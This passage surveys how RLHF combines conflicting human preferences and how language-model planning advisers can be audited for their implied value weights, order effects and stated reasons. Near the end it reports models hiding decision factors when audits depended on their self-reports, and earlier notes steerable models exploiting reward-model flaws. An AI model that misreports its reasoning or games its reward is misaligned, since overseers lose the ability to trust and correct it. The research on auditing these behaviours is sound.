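Asking each person for more information would also help. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the types of people in the population and how common each type is. A developer could then optimize for whatever welfare formula people chose. Without such conditions, raters must rank at least three answers, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026).

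### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) introduced a version of maximin for preference training. The developer sorts raters into groups, fits a reward model for each, and trains the language model to raise the average score of whichever group currently has the lowest.

A small group supplies little data, so its reward model may be poor. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, tested this with film reviews and two simulated groups. Both liked short reviews, but the minority cared more about a positive tone. When the minority supplied 20 percent of the data, maximin training gave it an average score of 0.673. At 1 percent, the score fell to 0.590, while training with the minority's true preferences gave 0.808. Their method, which learns what the groups have in common from everyone's data, raised the 1 percent result to 0.687. On maths problems, it helped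 minorities of up to 10 percent but did worse than ordinary maximin at 15 and 20 percent.

*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) compared three ways to combine group scores when training small language models to match survey answers from different countries and US demographic groups. One averaged the scores, one used only the lowest, and one gave more weight to groups that training had served badly so far. The third improved the worst-off group's result by up to 28 percent over averaging. When the models predicted how answers were distributed within each country, it also achieved a higher lowest score than the lowest-score method did. Using only one group's score at each step may therefore be an inefficient way to help the worst-off. The third method was not always better. For example, with the smallest model on one US task, the lowest-score method had the higher average, 0.823 against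 0.780. The study used another model to predict the groups' answers, so it did not test whether real members of those groups would be better served.

Maximin training also depends on a zero point that the data cannot determine. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 5 to all of one group's scores does not change its predictions.

| Plan | Towns' score | Anglers' score | Anglers' score plus 5 |
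|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 7 |

With the original scores, maximin picks B. After the shift, the towns have the lowest score under every plan, so maximin picks A. Regret would avoid this problem because it measures each group's loss from its own best plan, which cancels the shift. Even with regret, a large gap between two scores may reflect agreement within a group rather than strong feelings. Whoever draws the groups also decides which disagreements count. If the "towns" include a village that would lose its cemetery, the towns' average hides its objections.

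### Letting users set the weights

*One Model for All* (2026) says that standard training commits to a single average preference that the developer chose. Other researchers train models that users can steer by stating weights. The most direct way is to train a separate model for each set of weights, but *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) points out that the computation required grows with every set. It also notes that this approach searches for options that are best for some weighted sum, and such a search misses plan B.

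*Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) introduces LambdaMix, a method that needs only one training run. It leaves the original model unchanged and adds a small set of adjustments, called an adapter, for each objective. If a user asks for 70 percent helpfulness and 30 percent harmlessness, the model applies the two adapters in those proportions. During training, the proportions used to mix the adapters also weight the rewards, so the adapters learn to work together at many settings.

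With LambdaMix, changing the objectives' weights moved a 9-billion-parameter model's helpfulness score across a range of 1.93 points, compared with 0.30 for a model trained to read the weights from its prompt. Raising an objective's weight lowered its score once with LambdaMix and five times with the prompted model. LambdaMix also offered better trade-offs, with a hypervolume of 0.874 against 0.776, although a different method did better on one of the four models tested. An AI adviser that accepts weights typed into a chat may therefore respond to them only slightly. *MATO* (2026) also found that prompting was a poor way to steer models, but warned that models trained to follow weights were more likely to exploit flaws in the reward model without giving better answers.

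A user who sets both weights to 50 percent still doesn't know the exchange rate, because LambdaMix rescales each reward according to how much it varies among several answers to the same prompt. If the answers differ greatly in helpfulness and barely in harmlessness, the rescaling makes the two differences count about equally. Plan D caused the same problem when the river authority normalised its ratings. Karouzos and Aletras have a practical reason for rescaling, since hypervolume fell to 0.848 without it.

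The scores came from learned reward models, which can themselves merge raters who disagree. Someone who gives harmlessness more weight is then giving more weight to other people's combined idea of harm. Averaging over many prompts can also make extreme recommendations look like a compromise. A chatbot that recommended plan A half the time and plan C the other half would average 55 on both supply and river health, yet every resident would get one-sided advice.

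### Keeping the rewards separate

Steerable models build on a broader proposal, *multi-objective reinforcement learning*, which keeps the reward as a list of numbers during training. This approach is one response to Eckersley's argument that AI systems should not rank every pair of outcomes with certainty. The climate study with 12 learning agents used this approach to produce a set of policies.

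Karouzos and Aletras recently tested whether using one steerable model reduces performance, by comparing LambdaMix with separate models each trained on one fixed set of weights. At equal weights, LambdaMix did better on both objectives, scoring 5.59 on helpfulness and 8.49 on harmlessness, compared with 5.04 and 7.75 for the better of the two models trained for that balance.

These experiments involved only two objectives. In steps of 10 percentage points, there are 11 ways to divide the weight between two objectives but 1,001 ways to divide it among five. Few users would explore so many, so the developer's default setting would probably determine the result in most cases.

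Some methods do not ask the user for weights. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) presents one and proves that it reaches a point where no small change can improve one objective without harming another. The method outperformed earlier ones in tests on models with 125 million to 7 billion parameters. But many balances between objectives meet that condition. If training stops at one that strongly favours helpfulness, the proof does not justify that balance over the others.

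### The case for a single score

A single reward model is simpler to build than several, because the developer does not have to ask raters about their religion or income, or decide which groups deserve their own model. The same standard applies to every user's question, and the scores cannot produce a circular ranking. An auditor can run a fixed list of answer pairs through the model, compare the results with people's choices and repeat the test after each update. With a steerable model, the auditor would need to run the same test at many settings.

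Theory now gives this approach some support. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that RLHF does not usually fail simply because users have diverse preferences. Methods that respond to strength of feeling also carry risks. People can exaggerate, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that some of the links between social choice theory and the alternatives are not yet settled practice.

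The usual audit checks whether the score predicts raters' choices, not whether it combines them fairly. A model that always sides with the 60 percent would correctly predict 60 percent of individual choices, the most any single ranking of A and C could achieve. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that the training objective itself puts minorities at a disadvantage, so corrections after release address the effects but not the cause. A developer who keeps a single score could still report how often it agrees with each group, but would need the information about raters that the simple approach avoids collecting.

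### Whether preferences are the right target

All these remedies assume that a good AI system satisfies people's preferences, once someone has combined them properly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects that assumption and argues that people construct preferences from reasons and values, often while choosing, so a record of their choices omits their reasons. One resident may choose plan A because the town needs water, and another because of a false rumour that plan C would raise taxes. A reward model counts the two choices equally. Preferences can also change and, as Wang also argued, a single number cannot represent someone who finds two options incommensurable.

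Tan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. For an adviser to the river authority, the standards might include showing every undominated plan, reporting the weight at which the recommendation changes, and naming who would lose under each plan. The towns and the anglers could accept all three standards and still disagree about w.

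But people may disagree about standards too. The anglers might want the adviser to rule out any plan that lets the river run dry, while the towns might call that rule biased. Developers also have to train a model to follow the standards, often by asking people which of two answers follows them better. Halpern and colleagues similarly point out that written "constitutions" for AI systems are produced by combining people's views, and that someone must still decide what to do when principles conflict. The proposal is most useful where people agree more about how an adviser should behave than about what it should recommend.

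*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) treats the question as one of governance. On this view, a system can only be aligned enough for particular people, and with trade-offs, so institutions have to keep deciding who those people are and how others can contest the decision. LaCroix offers a way to diagnose such conflicts but no rule for settling them. If the river authority adopted this view, it would have to give the anglers a way to appeal when the adviser's developer changed the reward model.

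## Language models as planning advisers

If the river authority asked a language model which plan to build, the answer would not include a table of weights. The authority could ask the model for its weights, or infer them from the plans it recommends. Researchers have tried both and found that the results depend heavily on how they ask the question, and that the reasons a model gives only partly match its choices.

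### Asking simulated stakeholders for weights

The October 2026 healthcare study by Boresta and colleagues began by asking a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, to take the intake, provider and scheduler roles at an outpatient clinic. In each role, the model rated on a scale of 1 to 9 the importance of patients' waiting time, the provider's idle time and the provider's overtime. The researchers divided each rating by the total to get the weights.

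The first ratings were sensible. When the clinic's description showed patients waiting 25 to 40 minutes longer, the rating for waiting time rose by 0.5 to 0.7 points. Each role also gave its own main concern more weight than the other roles did in all 12 combinations of role and clinic condition.

The three agents then revised their ratings over three rounds. Their average response to longer waits fell from 0.59 points to 0.29 when they saw each other's scores, and to 0.19 when they also exchanged arguments. After the exchange of scores, the agents clearly kept their roles' priorities in only three of the 12 combinations and reversed them in six. One reason may be that they focused on each other's arguments more than on the waiting time. In the last two rounds, 96 percent of valid contributions cited another agent's argument. Across all three rounds, only 9 percent of valid contributions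 in the longer-wait condition mentioned the waiting time.

A planner who used such a panel to represent the towns and the anglers could therefore mistake the effects of the conversation for a compromise. It would be safer to keep each role's first ratings separate, or to average them by formula, which preserves the order of the roles. Even then, the study offers no evidence that the ratings resemble those of real patients or staff. *Intelli-Planner* (2026), an urban planning system, did check its ratings of stakeholder satisfaction with people. The ratings, produced by the older GPT-3.5, matched experts' judgments in 84 percent of 50 samples and residents' in 86 percent. But the researchers asked people whether they endorsed the model's reasoning, which may have encouraged them to agree.

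### Whether robust optimisation changed the decision

Boresta and colleagues next compared two ways of using the clinic weights. One used the average weights, and the other protected against the worst case within the range of weights. They applied both to a five-hour session with seven patients, which has 120 possible schedules but only five undominated results.

In one case, using the average weights produced a schedule with 50 minutes of waiting, 15 of idle time and 6 of overtime. The robust method produced one with 23 minutes of waiting, 25 of idle time and 16 of overtime. The robust schedule had more overtime, even though overtime had the largest average weight, because the first schedule scores badly if waiting has the highest weight in the range. The two methods produced different schedules in 10 of 16 comparisons.

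The researchers also inferred weights from choices. They had two larger Qwen models choose between pairs of plans for a hospital's minor injuries unit, described by average waiting time and weekly opening hours, and presented each pair in both orders. The 9-billion-parameter model picked the first plan 85 to 90 percent of the time. Predictions that also used the waiting times and opening hours were no more accurate than always predicting the first plan. In five extra pairs, one plan was better on both measures, but this model still picked the worse plan in 6 of 30 choices, always when it came first.

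The 27-billion-parameter model never made that mistake. But when the options involved a trade-off, it chose the first option 69 to 82 percent of the time, depending on its role. The outcomes clearly improved predictions in only two of the six combinations of model and role.

For the smaller model in the patient and physician roles, the plausible weight on waiting time ranged from 0 to 1, so its choices gave almost no information about its priorities. In those roles, the robust method picked a plan that no single weight selects, like plan B in the basin. Across all six cases, the robust method differed from the average-weight choice in five, but it differed from the choice based on the single weight that best fitted the model's choices in only three, none of them involving the larger model.

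Robust optimisation can protect against uncertainty about a weight only if the range of weights it considers includes the ones that matter. If that range mostly reflects a tendency to pick the first option, protecting against its worst case does not help patients.

### Larger models and inconsistent prices

The Qwen models are small, so the order effects may not carry over to the strongest systems. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a description of a person's preferences and asked each model to put dollar values on flights, apartments and hotel rooms.

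Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $400 for one flight and $460 for another, and both cost $350. The second flight is worth $60 more to that traveller, so its price could rise by $60 before they stopped preferring it. If the model answers $20 when asked directly how much the price could rise, no single set of values fits all its answers.

Depending on the model, the two kinds of question gave significantly different results in 42 to 88 percent of 48 comparisons. In 2 to 13 percent, the answers clearly favoured opposite offers. The best-fitting set of values missed the models' answers by 2 to 6 percent of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19 to 45 percent for hotels. Qwen 3.6 27B had the largest error on hotels but the fewest significant differences, possibly because its answers varied too much for the test to detect every inconsistency.

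People are inconsistent about prices too, and the study had no human comparison group. Inconsistency still matters for an adviser that turns conversation into weights, because two reasonable questions can lead to different recommendations. Asking both questions and showing the user any contradiction would be a simple precaution.

### Tests in water, climate and energy

There are fewer direct tests in planning, and most don't measure value weights. *Can large language models replicate human decision-making in water system management?* (Arnold, Giuliani and Castelletti, 2025) examined the models' written reasoning and found sophisticated quantitative arguments and an understanding of risk. *Can AI Make Energy Retrofit Decisions?* (2025) compares models' recommendations for home improvements with an established baseline on environmental benefit and economic feasibility. This comparison can show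 whether a model finds a good retrofit by a chosen standard, but not how a household should weigh the two criteria against each other.

*Unfolding the Interdisciplinary Complexities of Climate Science* (2026) uses a scoring scheme that comes closer. A climate-policy answer gets 0 if it ignores the question's central trade-off, 1 if it only mentions it and 2 if it analyses it thoroughly. An adviser that recommended plan A without mentioning the river would get 0. But an adviser could get 2 with any value of w, and someone has to decide in advance which trade-off is central.

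In *Framing the commons*, language-model agents discussed a shared farming river basin in eight runs with different role descriptions and ways of presenting the information. They supported the option with few restrictions in every run except one whose framing stressed responsibility for long-term health, even when the material clearly described droughts, shortages and crop losses. Eight runs are too few to rule out chance, but the result suggests that a role description can act as a value weight. *Who Speaks for the Water?* (2026), a simulation of Chile's Longaví basin, makes a related choice explicit by giving its actors different amounts of influence over the debate, which an auditor can see and change.

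### Working out the weights from the advice

In the basin, a recommendation of plan A implies only that the weight w is at least 0.5, and no weighted sum would lead to a recommendation of plan B. An auditor can narrow the range of possible values for w by changing the options.

Suppose the auditor offers the adviser pairs of plans. In each pair, one plan has s more points of supply and the other has r more points of river health. The supply-heavy plan has the higher weighted sum when w is above r/(s + r).

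| Extra supply (s) | Extra river health (r) | Supply-heavy plan wins if w is above | Adviser recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 0.20 | Supply-heavy plan |
| 60 | 40 | 0.40 | Supply-heavy plan |
| 50 | 50 | 0.50 | Supply-heavy plan |
| 40 | 60 | 0.60 | Supply-heavy plan |
| 20 | 80 | 0.80 | River-heavy plan |

This adviser behaves as if w lies between 0.6 and 0.8. If the auditor asks residents the same questions and finds that w is typically 0.7 in the towns and 0.3 among the anglers, the adviser is giving everyone advice that fits the town residents' weights.

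Real answers are less tidy, so the auditor should present each pair several times in both orders and fit a formula like the one Boresta and colleagues used:

P(supply-heavy plan) = 1/(1 + e^(−[k(ws − (1 − w)r) + gz]))

Here z is 1 if the supply-heavy plan comes first and −1 if it comes second. The auditor estimates w, the weight; k, which measures how closely the choices follow the weighted sum; and g, which measures any preference for the first option. If k is near zero, the estimate of w is unusable, however precise it looks. If the adviser keeps recommending B from the original three plans, the auditor should drop the weighted sum and try another rule, such as minimum standards.

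Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, show that the fitting step can work. They asked four families of models, each in two settings, to choose between options rated low, medium or high on four attributes. For policies, the attributes were effectiveness, compliance, safety and ease of implementation. Weights fitted to 400 problems predicted 83 percent of choices on new policy problems, and 80 percent across policies, drugs and software. In a similar audit, *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) randomises hotel features and compares the model's weights with published evidence about human customers.

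An audit can also leave several explanations open. If every supply-heavy plan in the test is also cheaper, an adviser that ranks plans only by cost will appear to rank them by supply. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) addresses this by estimating a range of possible objectives for a language model and narrowing it with further rounds of evidence. In the basin, the auditor could add pairs in which the supply-heavy plan costs more.

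Auditors have tested the main steps separately, but none of these studies fitted a planning adviser's weights and compared them with those of the people the plan would affect.

### What a fuller report would contain

An adviser that used Pareto exploration, regret analysis and scenario discovery would give the river authority more than a single top-ranked option. Suppose the towns set w between 0.6 and 0.8, and the anglers set it between 0.2 and 0.4. The adviser could then report this table for steady inflow.

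| Undominated plan | Supply | River health | Towns' largest regret | Anglers' largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | 0 | 42 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 26 | 26 |
| C | 20 | 90 | 42 | 0 |

The recommendation would also include the value weight at which the advice changes, which is w = 0.5 with steady inflow and higher if inflow falls. Residents could then see who would lose under each plan and whether a better forecast might change their minds.

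The numbers should come from a simulation and a solver. Liu, Fu and colleagues, who developed the decision assistant DeLLMa, found that language models can make poor decisions under uncertainty when asked for them directly, especially as problems become more complex. A language model may be more useful for setting up the analysis and explaining it.

In *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty*, Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure in which a language model sets up the planning problem. The language model turns a plain-language description of the problem into objectives, options and uncertainties. It then identifies different perspectives on the problem, combines everything into one model and writes Python code that the EMA Workbench can run. ChatGPT 5.2 Instant produced acceptable results for the lake problem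 and for a wind-power producer's bidding strategy after a few rounds of human correction. Code for the lake problem is public, so ChatGPT may have learned it in training. The bidding problem was a better test because earlier studies had implemented it in different ways. Both cases were hypothetical, and the procedure ends before anyone compares plans.

Other systems, such as Ceyhan's ParetoChat, help people choose from a list of trade-offs. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025) presents a system with two methods, which Boresta and colleagues describe. In the first, a language model turns a person's stated priorities into a linear scoring formula, which could never select plan B. In the second, the model picks winners from small batches and then chooses among them, so it could select B. The second method avoids the weighted sum, but the results on order effects suggest that it should shuffle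 the batches and repeat the process. The same seven researchers wrote the LISTEN paper and the later study of inconsistent prices.

People can also search for robust solutions without a language model. *Let decision-makers direct the search for robust solutions* (Shavazipour, Kwakkel and Miettinen, 2025) offers an interactive method for problems with several objectives and many possible futures. Showing that a language model improves on such tools requires comparing it with them.

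Boresta and colleagues calculated a flip point for two minor injuries unit plans, whose ranking reversed when the weight on waiting time reached 0.658. The larger model's estimated weight in the operations role was very close to this, at 0.645. But the plans differed by only one minute of average waiting and eight opening hours a week, and choosing the wrong one hardly changed the weighted score. An adviser should therefore report how much the choice affects the outcome along with the flip point, or users may worry about a choice that barely matters. None of these systems has yet given undominated plans, flip points and each group's regret together to real people who disagreed.

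### A menu of models with different priorities

People might each use a model that shares their priorities, instead of all using one adviser that explains the trade-offs. Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, tested whether existing models offer enough choice. They gave 27 models and 1,649 people in the United States ten dilemmas, one for each pair of five values: safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. In one, a user with little savings wants to resign after a bad day, and the model can either write the resignation letter at once or go through the risks first.

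A person's or model's weight on a value is the share of consistent choices that favoured it. None of the 23 models that answered consistently enough put autonomy or helpfulness first, although 37 percent of participants did. A participant's regret is the gap between the best score any possible model could give them and the best score on the available menu. The researchers also calculated regret for imaginary models devoted entirely to one value.

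| Menu | Average regret | Regret of the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| The 23 existing models | 0.140 | 0.201 (autonomy first) |
| Honesty and autonomy | 0.074 | 0.247 (equity first) |
| Safety, honesty and autonomy | 0.032 | 0.215 (equity first) |
| Three models chosen to help the worst-served group | 0.045 | 0.093 |

The "trilemma" is that a developer generally cannot keep the menu small, give each person the best available match and also equalise regret between groups. The last two rows show this conflict, where the menu with the lowest average regret leaves people who put equity first worse off than the existing models do.

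The missing models are a real gap, but the size of the improvement from adding them depends heavily on the scoring formula. A participant's score is a weighted sum, which favours extremes, as in the basin. Suppose someone's weights are 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. A model with exactly those weights scores 0.225 for that person, while one devoted entirely to their top value scores 0.30, so the formula gives a perfect match a regret of 0.075. When the researchers rewarded closeness instead, the existing models still looked narrow, but the best small menu consisted of three models with mixed priorities.

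The survey's design also gives the ideal models an advantage. Each value appears in only four of the ten dilemmas, so a model that answers all ten consistently can't put more than 40 percent of its weight on one value. The ideal models, which are imaginary, put 100 percent on one. A real model could do that only by answering the other six dilemmas inconsistently, and the researchers' consistency check would then exclude it. The 47 percent reduction in regret reported for two ideal models is therefore not a forecast of what two real ones would achieve.

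The study also tested only default settings, which users may be able to change with instructions. Defaults still matter because many people never change them. They can also shift between model versions. The weight on autonomy fell between the oldest and newest models in five of the six families, mainly in low-stakes dilemmas such as the resignation letter. An authority that had audited one version of its adviser would need to repeat the audit after an update.

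As with the coffee ratings in the previous section, a wider menu suits private choices better than shared ones like the river plan.

### When people want one answer

Many users will not want a table of regrets, and a busy official may reasonably ask for a single recommendation. An adviser can give one and still show what it depends on: "A, if you put more than half the weight on supply; otherwise C." If one plan is best for every weight and forecast under discussion, the adviser can just name it. If the best plan depends on a contested weight, an unconditional answer is only slightly shorter, and it means the adviser has settled the dispute for the user.

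### Steering through objectives and summaries

A language model can influence the result without assigning any weights, by selecting which considerations to include. *LAMDA* uses language models to turn written descriptions of a problem into influence diagrams, which map its decisions, uncertainties and values. This saves expert effort, but a model then proposes the framing before anyone compares the options.

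*SEED-SET* (2026) tests how a language model's selection of electricity supply scenarios changes when one stakeholder's objectives change. The model looked for scenarios that balanced the objectives of four stakeholders. Their lists had seven entries in all, two of them for cost. The researchers then removed cost from the utility operator's list. If the model gave every entry equal weight, this would cut cost's share of the total weight from 29 to 17 percent.

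The wording of a summary can also influence the reader's choice. "B gives up 40 points of supply" and "B more than doubles the river rating" are both accurate comparisons with plan A, but the first favours A and the second favours B. The authority could let each group add objectives before the search and correct the summary afterwards. It could also rerun the analysis with rival framings, as Quinn and colleagues did for the Red River, and report any change in the recommendation. These steps would still leave out people who did not know they were affected.

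### Whether stated reasons match the advice

An adviser might report that it weighs supply and river health equally while recommending plans as if w were 0.7. Freedman and Toni asked their models to name the attribute that mattered most in each choice. The named attribute matched the one that best explained the choice in the fitted formula only 61 percent of the time, or 70 percent for policies. Near-ties account for some of the mismatches. In the quarter of cases where the attributes were closest, the named and fitted attributes differed 42 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent where one attribute clearly led.

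The researchers then took 314 mismatches and removed one attribute at a time. Removing the attribute identified by the fitted formula changed the model's choice in 59 percent of cases, compared with 36 percent for the attribute the model had named. The fitted weights were therefore a better guide to the model's choices than its own explanations, though far from perfect.

Good decisions don't guarantee accurate explanations either. The models trained in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) all decided well but differed sharply in how accurately they reported their decision process. With training, models in *Self-Interpretability* (2025) learned to report their weights more accurately, including weights that the training had not changed, and became about as accurate as people.

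Any test of stated reasons also has to penalise both missing and false ones. An adviser that always lists every objective never omits a reason, but its list is useless. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) uses a score that gives such a model 0.50, the same as guessing.

How auditors choose what to check can also affect honesty. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that models shown the payoffs overwhelmingly hid factors when the checks depended on what they reported, and reported them truthfully when the checks did not. An auditor of the river adviser should therefore choose which objectives to test regardless of the reasons the adviser gives. If the adviser claims that river health decided its recommendation, the auditor can change the river ratings and see whether the recommendation changes, then do the same for objectives the adviser never mentioned.
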